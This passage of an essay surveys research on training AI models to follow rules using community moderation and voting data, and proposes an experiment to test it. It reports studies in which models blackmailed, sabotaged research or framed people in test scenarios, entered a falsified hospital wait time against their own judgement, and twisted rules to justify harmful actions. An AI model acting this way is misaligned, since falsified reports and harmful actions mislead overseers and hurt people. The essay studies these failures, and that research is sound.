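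| Rule-based rewards | As a check on the grader | Labels for assistants' answers |
| Deliberative alignment | As worked examples of applying a rule | The reasoning, which moderators seldom write down |
| Model spec midtraining | As illustrations in documents about a rule | The purpose of the rule |

Compliant comments could be useful in constitutional AI too. He and colleagues point out that constitutional AI doesn't explicitly check whether a principle applies to the situation, and a comment labelled "no rule broken" is an example of that judgement.

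The companies' current documents combine rules with judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A small set of hard rules always applies, while users and developers can override the defaults. The specification also includes short examples near difficult boundaries, usually with one compliant and one violating answer. A pair of comments from the same thread resembles these examples, but nobody wrote the pair to isolate a single difference. OpenAI reports that compliance with its specification rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, although some of the rise is due to changes in the specification since the older models were trained.

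Anthropic has moved further from fixed rules. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that an earlier constitution for its model, Claude, focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than judgement in each situation. Anthropic still gives Claude specific guidelines, but intends them never to conflict with the constitution as a whole. It acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. In such a system, cases that show why a rule exists would be more useful than cases where a moderator applied it mechanically.

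### Giving good advice and acting on it

The most encouraging evidence for transfer comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

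The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This worked as well as the larger set with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Advising someone else is closer to moderation than resisting temptation is, so the result makes it more plausible that learning to judge others' behaviour would carry over to a model's own. But the result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

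This is much stronger evidence for using cases to teach reasoning than for training on bare "remove" and "keep" labels. The tests also measured serious misconduct such as blackmail, and a model that avoids it may still fail to apply r/science's ban on medical advice.

A model can also judge correctly and then act differently. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave small open models the same scenarios in two forms, one asking what a person should do and the other putting the model in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will lose a bonus, and possibly her job, unless the average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 judged that Dana should report this honestly, but when told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

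OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. The model reasoned before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter, so the comparison isn't quite even. This difference can't explain the whole gap between judgement and action, because it also applied in the versions without the pressure, where the gap was smaller. When the model reasoned before acting, its choices were closer to its judgement.

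The gap also depended on training. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 had it, but Tulu 3, which another laboratory trained from the same base model, had no detectable gap. A developer who uses moderation cases to improve a model's judgement therefore still has to check how the model itself behaves.

Other research suggests that training in one role partly carries over to another. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models learned beliefs, such as that they were worthless, while playing an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. The beliefs kept 44% to 88% of their original strength when the models had a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt. Beliefs about oneself are very different from rules about medical advice, so this is only weak evidence that such rules would carry over too.

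### Judging and rewriting on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's neutrality policy makes it possible to compare judging and writing under the same rules. Under the policy, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts and prefer non-judgemental language. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked three models whether individual edits were biased. Half of the edits were ones Wikipedia editors had corrected for bias, and half were the corrected versions. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models the full policy or ten labelled examples made no reliable difference.

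Some errors came from reacting to single words. For example, GPT-4 flagged an edit for stating an opinion as fact when the edit only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 edits known to be biased and asked it to make them neutral. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Not counting very common words, editors removed an average of 2.4 words and added 1.4, while GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0.

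The 79% doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at rewriting than at judging, because it was told that each edit was biased, and a model that deleted every word would score 100%. Criticising the edit first, as in constitutional AI, made GPT-4 more thorough but less precise. Without an instruction to keep changes small, the share of the editors' removals that it matched rose from 77% to 89%, while the share of its own removals that matched theirs fell from 37% to 29%.

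Yet 147 paid readers, who didn't know which version was which, chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. A model that was poor at spotting bias could still write text that outsiders found neutral. Better judging might therefore do little to raise readers' ratings of an assistant's answers, even if it helped the assistant make only the changes a community's experts want. The models are from early 2024, so their scores are out of date, but newer models could be tested the same way.

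### Training on what communities like

Votes are another record of what a community accepts, and researchers have used them to train models to write. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, collected over a million pairs of Reddit comments that answered the same question, in which the later comment had received at least twice as many upvotes. They put the subreddit's name, *r*, before each question, *x*, and trained a model to favour the preferred answer, *y*₁, over the other, *y*₂. The penalty for each pair is

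−log σ(β [log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*, *r*) / *p*₀(*y*₁ | *x*, *r*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *r*) / *p*₀(*y*₂ | *x*, *r*)])

Here *p*₀ is the model before this stage of training, and β controls how far the new model may move from it. The penalty falls as the preferred answer becomes relatively more likely.

Annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of a model trained without subreddit names by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest tied. In r/Conservative, they preferred them by 50.6% to 27.6%. Giving the model the wrong subreddit's name made its answers worse, so it was using the name. But when Kumar and colleagues trained separate models only to predict which comment got more votes, adding the name raised accuracy by no more than 1.2 percentage points. As on Wikipedia, results for judging text were a poor predictor of results for writing it.

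In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) train models without labelled preferences. Their method finds past conversations similar to the current one, then scores a possible reply by how closely its meaning resembles replies that the community accepted in those conversations. Training favours replies with higher scores. Annotators and experts preferred the trained models' replies to those of models prompted or fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

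Both methods teach a model to fit in with a community, and they treat a popular comment as a good example even if it breaks a rule. Neither method gives the model a rule that a developer could change. They are evidence that community data can change how an assistant writes, but not that it makes an assistant follow written rules more closely.

### Principles that can mean several things

Companies' principles are often vaguer than a subreddit's rules. A study by He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Claude's earlier constitution and had five models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or by its purpose, usually reduced disagreement, but some instructions worked for only some rules.

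They also had a model reword five rules to reduce disagreement, which they measured as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of interpretations that reach answer *y*. With 12 interpretations, *H* is 1 if they split evenly between "complies" and "doesn't comply", 0.41 if they split 11 to 1, and 0 if they all agree. Rewording a rule that required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty reduced the average *H* from 0.265 to 0.027.

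The new version replaces a duty with a prohibition: answers must not "promote or condone" these things. A neutral description of a medieval torture device would satisfy the new rule but arguably break the old one. Decided cases could help catch such changes. If rewording a rule reverses the answer in cases everyone considered settled, the rule's meaning has probably changed.

Some researchers want decisions to rely more on cases. *Case Law Grounding*, by Chen and Zhang, proposes retrieving past cases and deciding by those that apply, instead of reasoning from abstract guidelines. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that this is attractive because people who can't agree on what fairness means may still agree about particular cases. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests using precedents as anchoring examples in training and continuing to consult them afterwards. However, most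 moderation records lack the reasoning needed to apply a precedent in a different setting.

Cases from communities can't settle conflicts between a company's own principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, so following the instruction conflicts with giving sound business advice. Twelve models diverged substantially from one another on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 such requests.

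Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five models failed together on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most. The three models that served as judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. A judge trained on subreddit moderators' decisions might be more consistent, but those decisions don't cover how much a company values obedience over candour.

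### An experiment that would settle more

A direct test could start with three copies of the same assistant. One would train on moderation cases with the rules and explanations, another on the same comments and decisions without the rules, and the third, as a control, on an equal amount of ordinary conversation. All three would then answer requests under rules they hadn't seen in training. People who didn't know which copy wrote each answer would judge whether it followed the rules and whether it was useful.

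If the rules copy did better than the control but no better than the habits copy, the written rules would have added nothing. The researchers would need about 900 answers from each copy, a modest number for a laboratory, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 80% to 85%.

### Objections to the transfer

Community rules mostly forbid things, while an assistant has to do things, which is a possible objection to training on them. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) classified 67,545 rules and found that 60% were restrictive and 26% told people what to do. That still leaves many rules that require action, though some are vague, such as "Be nice!" OpenAI's hard rules are also mostly prohibitions, so the cases suit that part of its specification. But an assistant can obey every prohibition by refusing to answer, so any training on these cases needs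 a separate score for helpfulness and should include duties such as r/AskHistorians' rule that members must cite all quotes.

Another difference is that moderators see posts, while assistants receive requests. According to OpenAI, a model should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. The same insult would be a violation if nobody had asked. Including the parent comment helps when it contains a request, and communities such as r/RoastMe provide some natural examples of requested insults. But moderation records contain nothing comparable to an assistant's actions, such as sending emails or deleting files.

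The difference in stakes and authority is harder to address. An assistant can't always undo a payment the way a moderator can restore a comment. Obeying a rule can also do harm. In some of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, following a written approval rule hurt someone who wasn't present, but reasoning before acting still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards the rule. A developer can rank community rules low in the chain of command and add cases in which a higher rule overrides them, such as one where a local rule requires members to post a stranger's address. Explaining the rules may also help. When Li, Wichers and colleagues trained one model on unexplained rules, it twisted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

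Volunteer moderators' biases could spread much further through an assistant than through one subreddit. If moderators remove criticism of themselves, an assistant trained on their decisions might learn to avoid criticising the company that runs it. Kumar and colleagues warn that training on community preferences can reinforce stereotypes and marginalise members who disagree with the majority. Other sources of labels are biased too. When labelling Wikipedia edits, ChatGPT 3.5 marked too many as biased and Mistral-Medium marked too few. A developer can reduce the problem by training only on decisions that independent readers agree are supported by the rule's text, but this discards many of the difficult cases.

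The people who wrote the comments didn't agree to this use of them, and a licence from Reddit gives only the company's permission. Gerard and Volkova caution that a community's acceptance of a post is neither endorsement nor consent, and that it reflects the values of those most able or willing to take part. Kumar and colleagues add that if someone later deletes a comment, there may be no way to make a trained model unlearn it.

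Developers can ask communities for permission, or write new cases based on public rules. A model wrote the advice that improved Claude's behaviour, so useful training examples don't have to come from real people's comments. That weakens the case for putting those comments into an assistant's training data. A few hundred real cases from communities that agree to supply them would be enough to test whether an assistant trained on invented cases can follow a real community's rules.
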